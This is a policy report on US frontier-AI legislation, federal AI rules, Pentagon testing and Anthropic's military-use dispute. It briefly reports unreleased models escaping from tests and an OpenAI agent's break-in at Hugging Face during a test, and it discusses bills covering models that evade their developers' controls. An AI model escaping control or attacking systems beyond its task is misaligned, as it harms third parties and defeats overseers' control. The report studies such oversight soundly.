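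About two weeks earlier, Warner had told Reuters that the alternative bill from Cruz and Klobuchar was well-intentioned but that much of it dealt with reports after something had gone wrong, and "we can't wait to have an incident". His criticism was only partly fair, because negotiators at the time were also considering whether to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products, both of which could happen before any harm.

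Cruz had no finished bill to offer in place of Warner's. On the morning of the objection, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether the negotiators could introduce one before the November election. If the Senate had passed Warner's bill, it would still have needed approval from the House and the president. Speaker Mike Johnson declined on the day of the objection to commit to any legislation, and Trump had suggested two weeks earlier that existing powers were enough.

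Warner promised on 1 October to keep pushing, but both of his bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and he would have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control the Senate and Cruz will lose the Commerce Committee chair, but any one senator will still be able to block a request for unanimous consent. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that the Democrat John Hickenlooper wants a new committee to take charge of AI. Cruz said that taking AI away from the existing committees "makes no sense", though he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

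## What other regulators has Congress proposed?

Most alternatives to Warner's boards would put a single official in charge of frontier AI, usually in the Commerce Department. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three detailed plans: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would create a new regulator in Commerce, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ mainly over who tests a model and whether its developer needs permission to release it.

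### Two forerunners

Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act in December 2024. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, run by a Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience. It would also have required eight agencies, including the NSA, to each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. This was sensible, because a civilian office needs people who know about weapons to judge weapons risks.

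Before deployment, the office would have reviewed models trained with more than 10^26 operations for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. But "deploy" meant giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so a model that a company used only internally would not have needed a review. This looks like a serious gap after unreleased models escaped from tests in the summer of 2026. The FRONTIER and SAFE AI bills both cover internal use.

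The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of September 2025 (S. 2938) proposed the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, as regulator. The department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme, and companies that failed to comply would pay at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025). Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that a system could not enter commerce until it met the bill's safety criteria.

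The programme was also meant to help Congress decide what kind of permanent regulator to create. Within 360 days, lawmakers would receive a detailed recommendation, which could include licensing or a new agency. MIRI, a research institute that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, welcomed this plan in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. It also noted that the bill would have the department consider nationalisation as a way to prevent or manage superintelligence.

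### The three current bills

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors | Obernolte and Trahan in July; Trahan alone for the November revision | Schiff | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer |
| Regulator | A new under secretary in Commerce | A new regulator in Commerce | Commerce, with many powers for CAISI |
| Coverage | More than 10^26 training operations, with extra duties for richer companies | Advanced models | Frontier models |
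| Who tests or audits | Private organisations that Commerce licenses | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block or correct | Emergency orders against an imminent catastrophic risk | No release without approval | Binding safety standards, and power to block a release |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day per violation, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Hashim and colleagues give no figure | Civil penalties, and liability for some harm to third parties |
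| State law | The July text overrides some state laws; the revision keeps stronger ones | Keeps stronger state laws | Keeps stronger state laws |

The FRONTIER column is based on the July text except where it mentions the revision. Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November, but the new bill text was still unpublished a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

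### FRONTIER and its private verifiers

Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that would override state AI laws. Trahan agreed after seeing what Anthropic's Mythos could do in cyberspace, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, led to the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced in July with two more sponsors from each party.

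The Commerce Secretary would appoint the new Under Secretary for AI Security without the Senate vote required under the 2024 bill. The regulator would therefore be less politically independent of the department.

The bill's duties depend on a developer's size:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model, and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred.
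- A large developer must also write and follow a public plan for managing catastrophic risk, hire an auditor every year and register with the under secretary.
- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire an independent verification organisation.

The revenue conditions leave a loophole. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on a powerful model but sold nothing would not count as large or very large unless an affiliate had enough revenue. It would have to report incidents but could avoid both kinds of outside check.

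The annual auditor judges whether a company has followed its own plan, much like the outside auditor under the Accord, while the verification organisation judges whether the plan and the company's safeguards are good enough. Under the U.S. House text, a model meets the organisation's standard if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass despite a considerable risk.

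The verifier would report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommended corrections, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether the response is adequate. The bill would require the under secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, but it does not itself require the company to make the corrections. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

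Each company would choose and hire its own verifier, so it might look for a lenient one. To prevent this, the bill would require verifiers to be independent of the AI industry. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and the company failed to fix it. But licensed verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes another incentive to be careful.

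Supporters of auditing mostly liked the July bill. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers, called it the strongest safety proposal to date, but still wanted some changes.

Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that private organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A verifier without clearances could check a company's safeguards but would have trouble judging whether an answer about nuclear weapons was dangerous.

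Many safety and consumer groups want binding standards as well as audits. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), they asked for the government, not AI companies, to set the safety rules. FRONTIER would only partly meet this request, by having the under secretary set minimum requirements for companies' risk plans. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards for models.

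### How an emergency order would work

The Commerce Secretary's emergency power under the FRONTIER Act would cover a model's development, sale and internal use. The Secretary could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The company would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too urgent.

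A company that received a provisional order on 1 March would have until 11 March to request a hearing, which the Commerce Department itself would hold. If the company asked on the last day, the Secretary would have to rule by 10 April. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April unless a final order replaced it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary would need a new finding based on current facts to renew it.

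Until the final order, the company could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June lasted 18 days, so a similar case could begin and end without a judge reviewing the evidence. The company would still be better off than Anthropic was. The provisional order would have to state its basis and what the company must do to have it lifted, and Congress would receive a copy within three days. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share the information behind the order and show that the evidence was adequate.

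A federal court in Washington could overturn a final order only if the order was arbitrary or unlawful, a standard that usually gives officials considerable leeway. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Commerce tried to use export controls for that purpose, as it may have done in June, the company could ask the court to stop it. But officials could give a different reason, such as keeping the technology from foreign adversaries, and argue that the clause did not apply.

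Anthropic showed lawmakers a draft bill with narrower grounds for blocking a model than FRONTIER's. Politico obtained the draft in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. These figures match FRONTIER's, but the draft covers only harm caused by biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model evading its developer's controls. FRONTIER also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes by a model acting without meaningful human oversight.

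Anthropic called its proposals sensible, but Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. FRONTIER's clause on exclusive powers raises a similar concern, though the bill gives the government more grounds to act. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic soon promised to revise its draft.

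### The dispute over state laws

The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Its targets included California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. States would still have been free to protect children, to regulate people and businesses that use AI, and to set rules for their own purchases.

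AI companies generally prefer one set of national rules to separate rules in each state. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed in June what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn the main state laws into federal law and then prevent states from going further. Companies would no longer have to follow several versions of the same requirement. But if the federal law proved too weak, states could not pass stricter rules, and Congress might take years to strengthen it.

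The safety groups' September letter asked Congress to set a minimum and let states go beyond it. Some conservatives also oppose overriding state laws. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called the idea a "non-starter" when the June draft appeared, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Trahan accepted much of this criticism in the November revision. States could keep laws that protect people better than the federal standard, which would override weaker ones. The change may have lost the bill some support, since Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan has said they are still talking. All three current plans let stronger state laws stand, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

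### MONITOR and the need for approval

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December as part of a package on frontier AI, according to Targeted News Service. The act would create a licensing system in which advanced models need approval before release. Independent organisations would test the models, as under FRONTIER.

The choice between a licence and an emergency order matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose testers need another month to determine whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. FRONTIER would let the company launch it unless the Commerce Secretary judged the risk imminent, while MONITOR would require the company to wait for approval. Waiting is safer if the model's weights will be public, because nobody can recall them, but an unnecessary wait could delay useful work.

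Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as effectively a formal version of the Trump administration's current approach. A formal system could improve on that approach if it gave companies known criteria and a way to appeal, neither of which Anthropic had in June.

Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced in November with the Republican Mike Lawler, deals with delay more directly. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with the option of another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This protects companies from a slow agency, but a staff shortage at the NSA could let an untested model onto the market.

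In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Schiff praised the idea of putting truly independent monitors inside AI companies. The House's SAFE AI Act goes further by making the monitors government evaluators.

### SAFE AI and the pace of development

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act on 19 November. A discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Hashim and colleagues rate it the strongest of the three proposals.

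Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. If such a rule had applied in July, Hugging Face might have been able to seek damages from OpenAI for its agent's break-in.

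In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, Jacobs argued that no industry gets to police itself. Maloy made the more modest case that companies should show they have "done their homework" and that Utah and other states should be able to add their own safeguards.

Inspectors with permanent access can notice what a company's periodic reports leave out, and they do not depend on the company for their pay. But the government would need many more of them. CAISI already struggles on a regular budget of $10 million, and people who can evaluate a frontier model can earn far more by helping to build one. Purser, who supports private audits, told AP that models are becoming harder to oversee as they grow more powerful, which would make the job difficult for both government inspectors and private auditors.

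SAFE AI is also the first bill to deal directly with how fast AI improves. CAISI could make companies set and keep to limits on the growth of their models' capabilities, or on what goes into developing them. It could also require "meaningful human oversight". CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research, in which models develop their successors without people.

A limit on inputs such as computing power would be fairly easy to check, but a limit on capabilities would need an agreed way to measure progress. The disagreement over how far DeepSeek trailed the American leaders suggests that such a measure will be hard to find.

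Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports a milder limit. In an outline for legislation published on 30 November, he suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop a more advanced one. He also supported government power to block unsafe models, but called a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, thinks slowing down is not enough and wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

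Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, suspend advanced AI development until regulators had set safety requirements, and permanently outlaw superintelligence, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The article notes that regulators would first need an enforceable definition of superintelligence.

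The biggest weakness of SAFE AI is that most of its measures would not start until 18 months after the president signed it, by which time companies may have released several new generations of models. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders almost immediately.

FRONTIER would not be much faster. Under the July text, the under secretary would have 180 days to write rules for verifiers, and very large developers would not have to hire one until a year after the first suitable verifier got its licence. If the rules took the full 180 days, the hiring requirement would also start about 18 months after enactment, and the first report could come six months later.

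### The stalled Senate talks

In September, Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune were discussing a different approach, in which developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Each company would largely decide the details. This would be easier to keep up to date than a list of technical rules, but companies would be less sure what the law required. Reuters could not determine what precautions the negotiators would count as reasonable.

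The role of the federal courts was also unsettled. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported that the negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have to block a model.

A court could review a ban before or after it took effect. A dangerous model might stay on sale during the case if officials had to persuade a judge first, but a company could lose weeks of sales to a mistaken ban if it could only challenge the ban once it was in force. One compromise would be to let the government suspend a model for a few days and require a judge's approval for anything longer, though FRONTIER gives Commerce considerably more time than that.

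The talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the negotiators had no bipartisan agreement and that his committee could not consider a bill until after the November election. Earlier that month, Klobuchar had said she wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models, which is closer to Schiff's and Warner's plans than to a general duty of care. No public account explains exactly why the talks stalled.

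### Putting CAISI into law

Congress could also give CAISI a permanent legal basis. Members of both parties have supported versions of this for some time in the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act. Under the latest version, the Commerce Secretary would appoint a director to oversee evaluations of American and competing AI systems, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

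Obernolte and Trahan included that plan in their June draft. CAISI would have received $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its regular budget, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). It would have written voluntary standards, received incident reports and licensed independent verifiers. The July text of the FRONTIER Act dropped the provision and does not mention CAISI. Instead, the new under secretary would receive the reports and license the verifiers.

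A statute would stop a president from abolishing CAISI by order, and more money would help it hire, but the statute would not necessarily make CAISI independent. Two directors left within about three months of each other in 2026, and that could happen again under a law that let the Commerce Secretary choose the director. Congress could require Senate confirmation, as the 2024 bill did for its under secretary, or limit the reasons for dismissal. It could also require CAISI to publish its findings, which would do more to prevent another halt like the one in June.

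In its June proposal, OpenAI supports a stronger CAISI as the government's main evaluator of frontier models and wants it to measure how much AI is helping to improve itself. This suits a company that wants to deal with one technically competent agency, but safety groups can support it too. It is harder to decide whether CAISI should only advise, as it does now, or issue binding rules, as it would under SAFE AI.

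### The new Congress and its committees

The FRONTIER, MONITOR, Hawley–Blumenthal and Gottheimer bills, like Warner's, will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless they become law first. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, with or without changes, but each will get a new number and start over in committee. The change of Congress will have little effect on SAFE AI, because its sponsors have only published a draft.

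Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if all of them agreed on a bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most legislation requires. Trump has suggested that he would not sign new AI rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

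According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), there are openings for bipartisan bills, but their scope and timing are uncertain. Voters may add some pressure, since 56% in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure does not show how many of them were worried about catastrophic risk rather than electricity bills.

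Democrats will also have to decide which committees write the legislation, which could affect which department becomes the regulator. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that FRONTIER, which would house its regulator in the Commerce Department, went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science. Gottheimer's bill, which relies on the NSA, went to Energy and Commerce and to Intelligence.

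The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order that the most powerful AI systems be slowed down or stopped, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and it went to the Homeland Security Committee. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company has not offered to others, so it might not have covered that attack, which began during a test and involved an unreleased model. FRONTIER counts loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, and that part of its definition makes no exception for tests.

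A committee that writes a bill usually wants to oversee the agency that carries it out, so it has a reason to favour a department it already supervises. This helps the Commerce Department, which the Senate Commerce Committee oversees. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, is in line to chair it and has published a plan for governing frontier AI. An entirely new department, such as the one Sanders wants, would probably face more resistance from existing committees, because none could be sure of keeping control.

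Hickenlooper's proposed select committee would coordinate the Senate's work across these boundaries. Senator Chris Van Hollen has instead suggested a joint House and Senate panel, which would develop broader proposals while existing committees worked on bills that are nearly ready (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a House select panel to protect their own jurisdictions. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker in January, had not ruled out a House panel as of October. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has not said whether he supports a joint committee.

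## What rules and checks already govern AI inside defence, intelligence and other agencies?

The rules for the government's own AI depend mainly on what each system is for. Civilian agencies, and the Pentagon's ordinary office systems, follow memoranda from the White House budget office. Systems for intelligence, military command and weapons follow a presidential memorandum and the departments' own directives, some of which the public cannot read. In both cases, the agency that uses a model does most of the checking.

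### What counts as a national security system

Federal law (44 U.S.C. 3552) defines a national security system as an information system that meets at least one of six conditions. An agency may run the system itself or have a contractor or another organisation run it. The conditions below follow the text published by NIST, and the examples are hypothetical.

| Condition | A system that would meet it |
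| --- | --- |
| Involves intelligence activities | A model that summarises intercepted messages for analysts |
| Involves code-making or code-breaking for national security | Software that helps the NSA read foreign codes |
| Involves command and control of military forces | A network that carries a commander's orders to units |
| Involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon | Guidance software in a missile |
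| Is critical to the direct fulfilment of a military or intelligence mission | A tool that plans refuelling flights during an air campaign |
| Is protected at all times by the procedures for classified information | A chatbot on a Top Secret network |

A military command that uses a model on a classified network to rank possible targets is clearly running a national security system. A Pentagon system that calculates soldiers' pay normally doesn't count as one, because the law excludes routine administrative and business systems, such as those for payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management.

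That exclusion applies only to the fifth condition, so a payroll system for undercover officers could still qualify if its contents were always classified. Logistics is harder to place, because ordering office furniture is routine but deciding which unit gets ammunition during a battle probably isn't.

The definition of a national security system depends on the system, not on the department or the model. The Pentagon can use the same frontier model in a national security system that studies satellite images and in an ordinary one that drafts job advertisements. The definition also covers contractors, so moving the work to a company's servers does not change a system's status. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Applicability to national security systems* (2023) contains an older definition, for technology purchases, that mentions only systems "operated by the Federal Government".

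### The budget office's rules for civilian agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for AI outside national security systems. In memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), OMB director Vought told agencies to adopt AI faster but to take extra care with "high-impact" uses. The memorandum replaced a Biden-era one and was still in force in late August 2026, when the government's personnel agency applied it to hiring, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

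A use of AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Effects on critical infrastructure and sensitive government information also count. OMB presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by visa applicants and detecting fraud in government benefits.

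A benefits agency that wants to use a frontier model to flag claims that look fraudulent must first test the model in a way that reflects the results the agency expects in practice. If the developer will not share the model itself, the agency can run sample claims through the model and study its answers.

The agency must also write an impact assessment, which covers the purpose of the system, the quality of the data, the costs and the likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help to develop the system has to review the assessment, and an official has to sign to accept the risk. Once the system is running, the agency must:

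- monitor it for errors and unexpected harm
- train the staff who use it
- keep suitable human oversight
- give people a timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal
- let users and the public comment on it where appropriate

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these steps for their high-impact systems and must stop using any system that does not comply. These rules can catch harms to individuals, such as a wrongly stopped benefit, that tests for catastrophic risk would miss. But the reviewer and the official who accepts the risk both work for the agency that wants to use the system.

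An agency's chief AI officer can also waive some of the requirements after finding in writing that meeting them would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, short pilot projects are exempt if the officer approves them.

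The easiest way for an agency to avoid the requirements for high-impact AI may be to decide that a use is not high-impact. On 27 August the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) told agencies that four uses of AI in hiring generally fall outside the category, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*. One is support for evaluating applicants, including screening and summarising résumés. This use stays outside the category if an official independently reads the underlying documents and decides on that basis, but it is high-impact if the official merely approves the model's output.

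This distinction is reasonable but hard to police. A manager with 400 applications and a model's ranked list will be tempted to read only the top 20, and the paperwork may look the same whether or not they read the rest. When an agency decides that a use in a category presumed to be high-impact is not high-impact, it must document the decision and publish a summary, so outsiders could at least find out about it.

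Each agency must also publish an inventory of its AI uses at least once a year. The Defense Department doesn't have to list individual uses, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventory altogether. The intelligence agencies are also exempt from the rules on high-impact AI, even for systems outside national security, although OMB encourages them to comply.

The Pentagon does not have that second exemption. If it used a model to recommend civilian employees for promotion, it would normally have to test the model and assess its impact. But the public would be less likely to learn about it than if the Labor Department did the same thing.

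National security systems are exempt from all of M-25-21. The Biden administration's earlier memoranda had the same exemption, according to Thomson Reuters' *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements* (2025).

In December 2025 an OMB memorandum added rules on buying large language models to implement the president's policy against ideological bias in AI. Vendors must give agencies an acceptable use policy and a model card that describes training, risk measures and scores on tests of accuracy and bias, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Lawfare reported that national security systems are exempt, though agencies are encouraged to apply the rules to them, and that the memorandum expires after two years. Model cards could give civilian agencies useful information,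 but the memorandum mainly covers accuracy and political neutrality, not dangerous capabilities.

### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

President Biden issued separate rules for national security systems in October 2024. The framework that came with his National Security Memorandum-25 prohibited some uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or removing human control from a decision to use nuclear weapons. For other high-impact uses, it required risk assessments, testing and human oversight, much like OMB's civilian rules.

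Many of the prohibited uses were already illegal, and the agencies largely enforced the framework themselves. But the written list gave an analyst or a military lawyer a specific rule to cite when a superior asked for a system that would break it.

President Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He argued that earlier administrations had slowed the military's adoption of AI with bureaucracy and left the military dependent on single vendors. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

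Some safeguards remain. Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Their systems must be reliable and controllable, meaning that staff can monitor and correct the systems' behaviour. Commanders and agency heads are still responsible for protecting civil liberties. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

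These safeguards are limited because they mostly restate existing law. A ban on unlawful surveillance does not cover surveillance that is legal only because Congress never imagined it. For example, a model could combine millions of commercially available records about Americans into individual profiles, a task that would have required far too many analysts to do by hand.

More detailed rules may exist. OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, were supposed to issue a policy for AI in national security systems by 3 September. The policy was supposed to match the civilian rules in M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate", so it could bring back impact assessments and reports on AI use. A classified annex was due the same day. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard testing methods for White House review. It is unclear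 how much of this work the agencies have finished, and the public may never see some of it.

### What vendors must accept

NSPM-11 also limits what AI companies can do after a sale. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of a system the military depends on. A company also cannot make material changes without the government's knowledge and approval.

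Commanders have good reason to want this rule, because they should not have to wonder whether a supplier will switch off a system during a rescue. The rule also applies when a developer discovers a dangerous flaw and wants to correct it at once. The company could offer a new version, but the government would decide whether and when to install it.

Where the law allows, agency heads must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the policies in NSPM-11. An agency head can waive this requirement for up to a year for reasons such as an operational need or a test programme, but must report the waiver to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days. NSPM-11 does not require a report to Congress. Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the president's policies into contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate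 Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026).

### Autonomous weapons and targeting

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It doesn't ban them, but their design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (Associated Press, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). Senior officials must review most such weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them, though the deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews for an urgent military need.

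NSPM-11 gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth until 3 September to update the directive and requires annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether he met the deadline. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued that the definitions needed an update because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

The directive matters less for frontier models than its prominence suggests, because a language model is more likely to sort intelligence and recommend targets than to steer a missile. If a human then decides whether to fire, the model and weapon together probably don't count as an autonomous weapon under the 2023 definition, even if the human has ten seconds to decide and almost always accepts the model's recommendation.

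The Pentagon expects AI to take on more of this work. In April 2026 it revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, but that in future systems AI may initiate them while humans monitor. It adds that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

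A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The official was describing current practice and the doctrine is about the future, so both accounts can be true. In September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which will build and supply autonomous systems, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

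The Pentagon's rules for AI-written software are more precise. Since 8 September, developers have had to treat such code as unverified, and a human must approve any AI-generated change that affects security or safety. Teams must also record which models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. If a model was found to insert a subtle flaw, investigators could use those records to find the affected programs.

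### The Pentagon's own testers

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office buys AI for the defence department, spreads its use and helps to test it. Since August 2025 the office has reported to Emil Michael, whose job includes getting new technology to the troops. Even if its staff test well, a bad result delays a programme run by their own department.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has more independence. Congress created the post in 1983 so that someone other than the people developing a weapon would judge whether it works under realistic conditions. The director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress. But in May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46. The office also concentrates on major programmes, so it could easily overlook a chatbot bought as a cloud service.

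The Pentagon tests frontier models before using them. Each time Anthropic supplied a new version of its model Claude, the department and its cloud providers ran security tests and their own evaluations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The testers gave the model prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with those of other models and people. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised the tests. The order does not include the scores.

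Congress also required the Pentagon to form an internal AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, led by the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The requirement is in section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, the annual law that sets military policy. The committee must develop policy for AI more advanced than anything in use today, including artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. It must consider how to evaluate, adopt and control such systems.

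The committee must report to the congressional defence committees by 31 January 2027 and will close at the end of that year. It could be useful because most Pentagon rules deal with the weapons and software of a few years ago. But its members run the department whose AI they are considering. The same act also calls for a team under the Chief Digital and AI Officer to build a common method for assessing the department's models.

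### Anthropic's two limits on military use

A company can restrict a government agency's use of its AI by writing limits into a contract. Anthropic tried this with the Pentagon, and their dispute shows how much such limits can constrain an agency.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon gained access to a special version, Claude Gov, in March 2025. Anthropic passed an 18-month vetting process for a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million.

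Anthropic allowed military customers to use its models for some purposes that it forbade to ordinary users, including analysing foreign intelligence and carrying out offensive cyber operations. It kept its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout. The company could not see the department's prompts or shut down a model once the department had installed it, so it had no technical means to enforce either prohibition and relied on the department to comply.

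In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. In January 2026, Hegseth required a similar clause in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to give up these two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Michael practical reasons in a series of emails. He said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also said that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, and that the model might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

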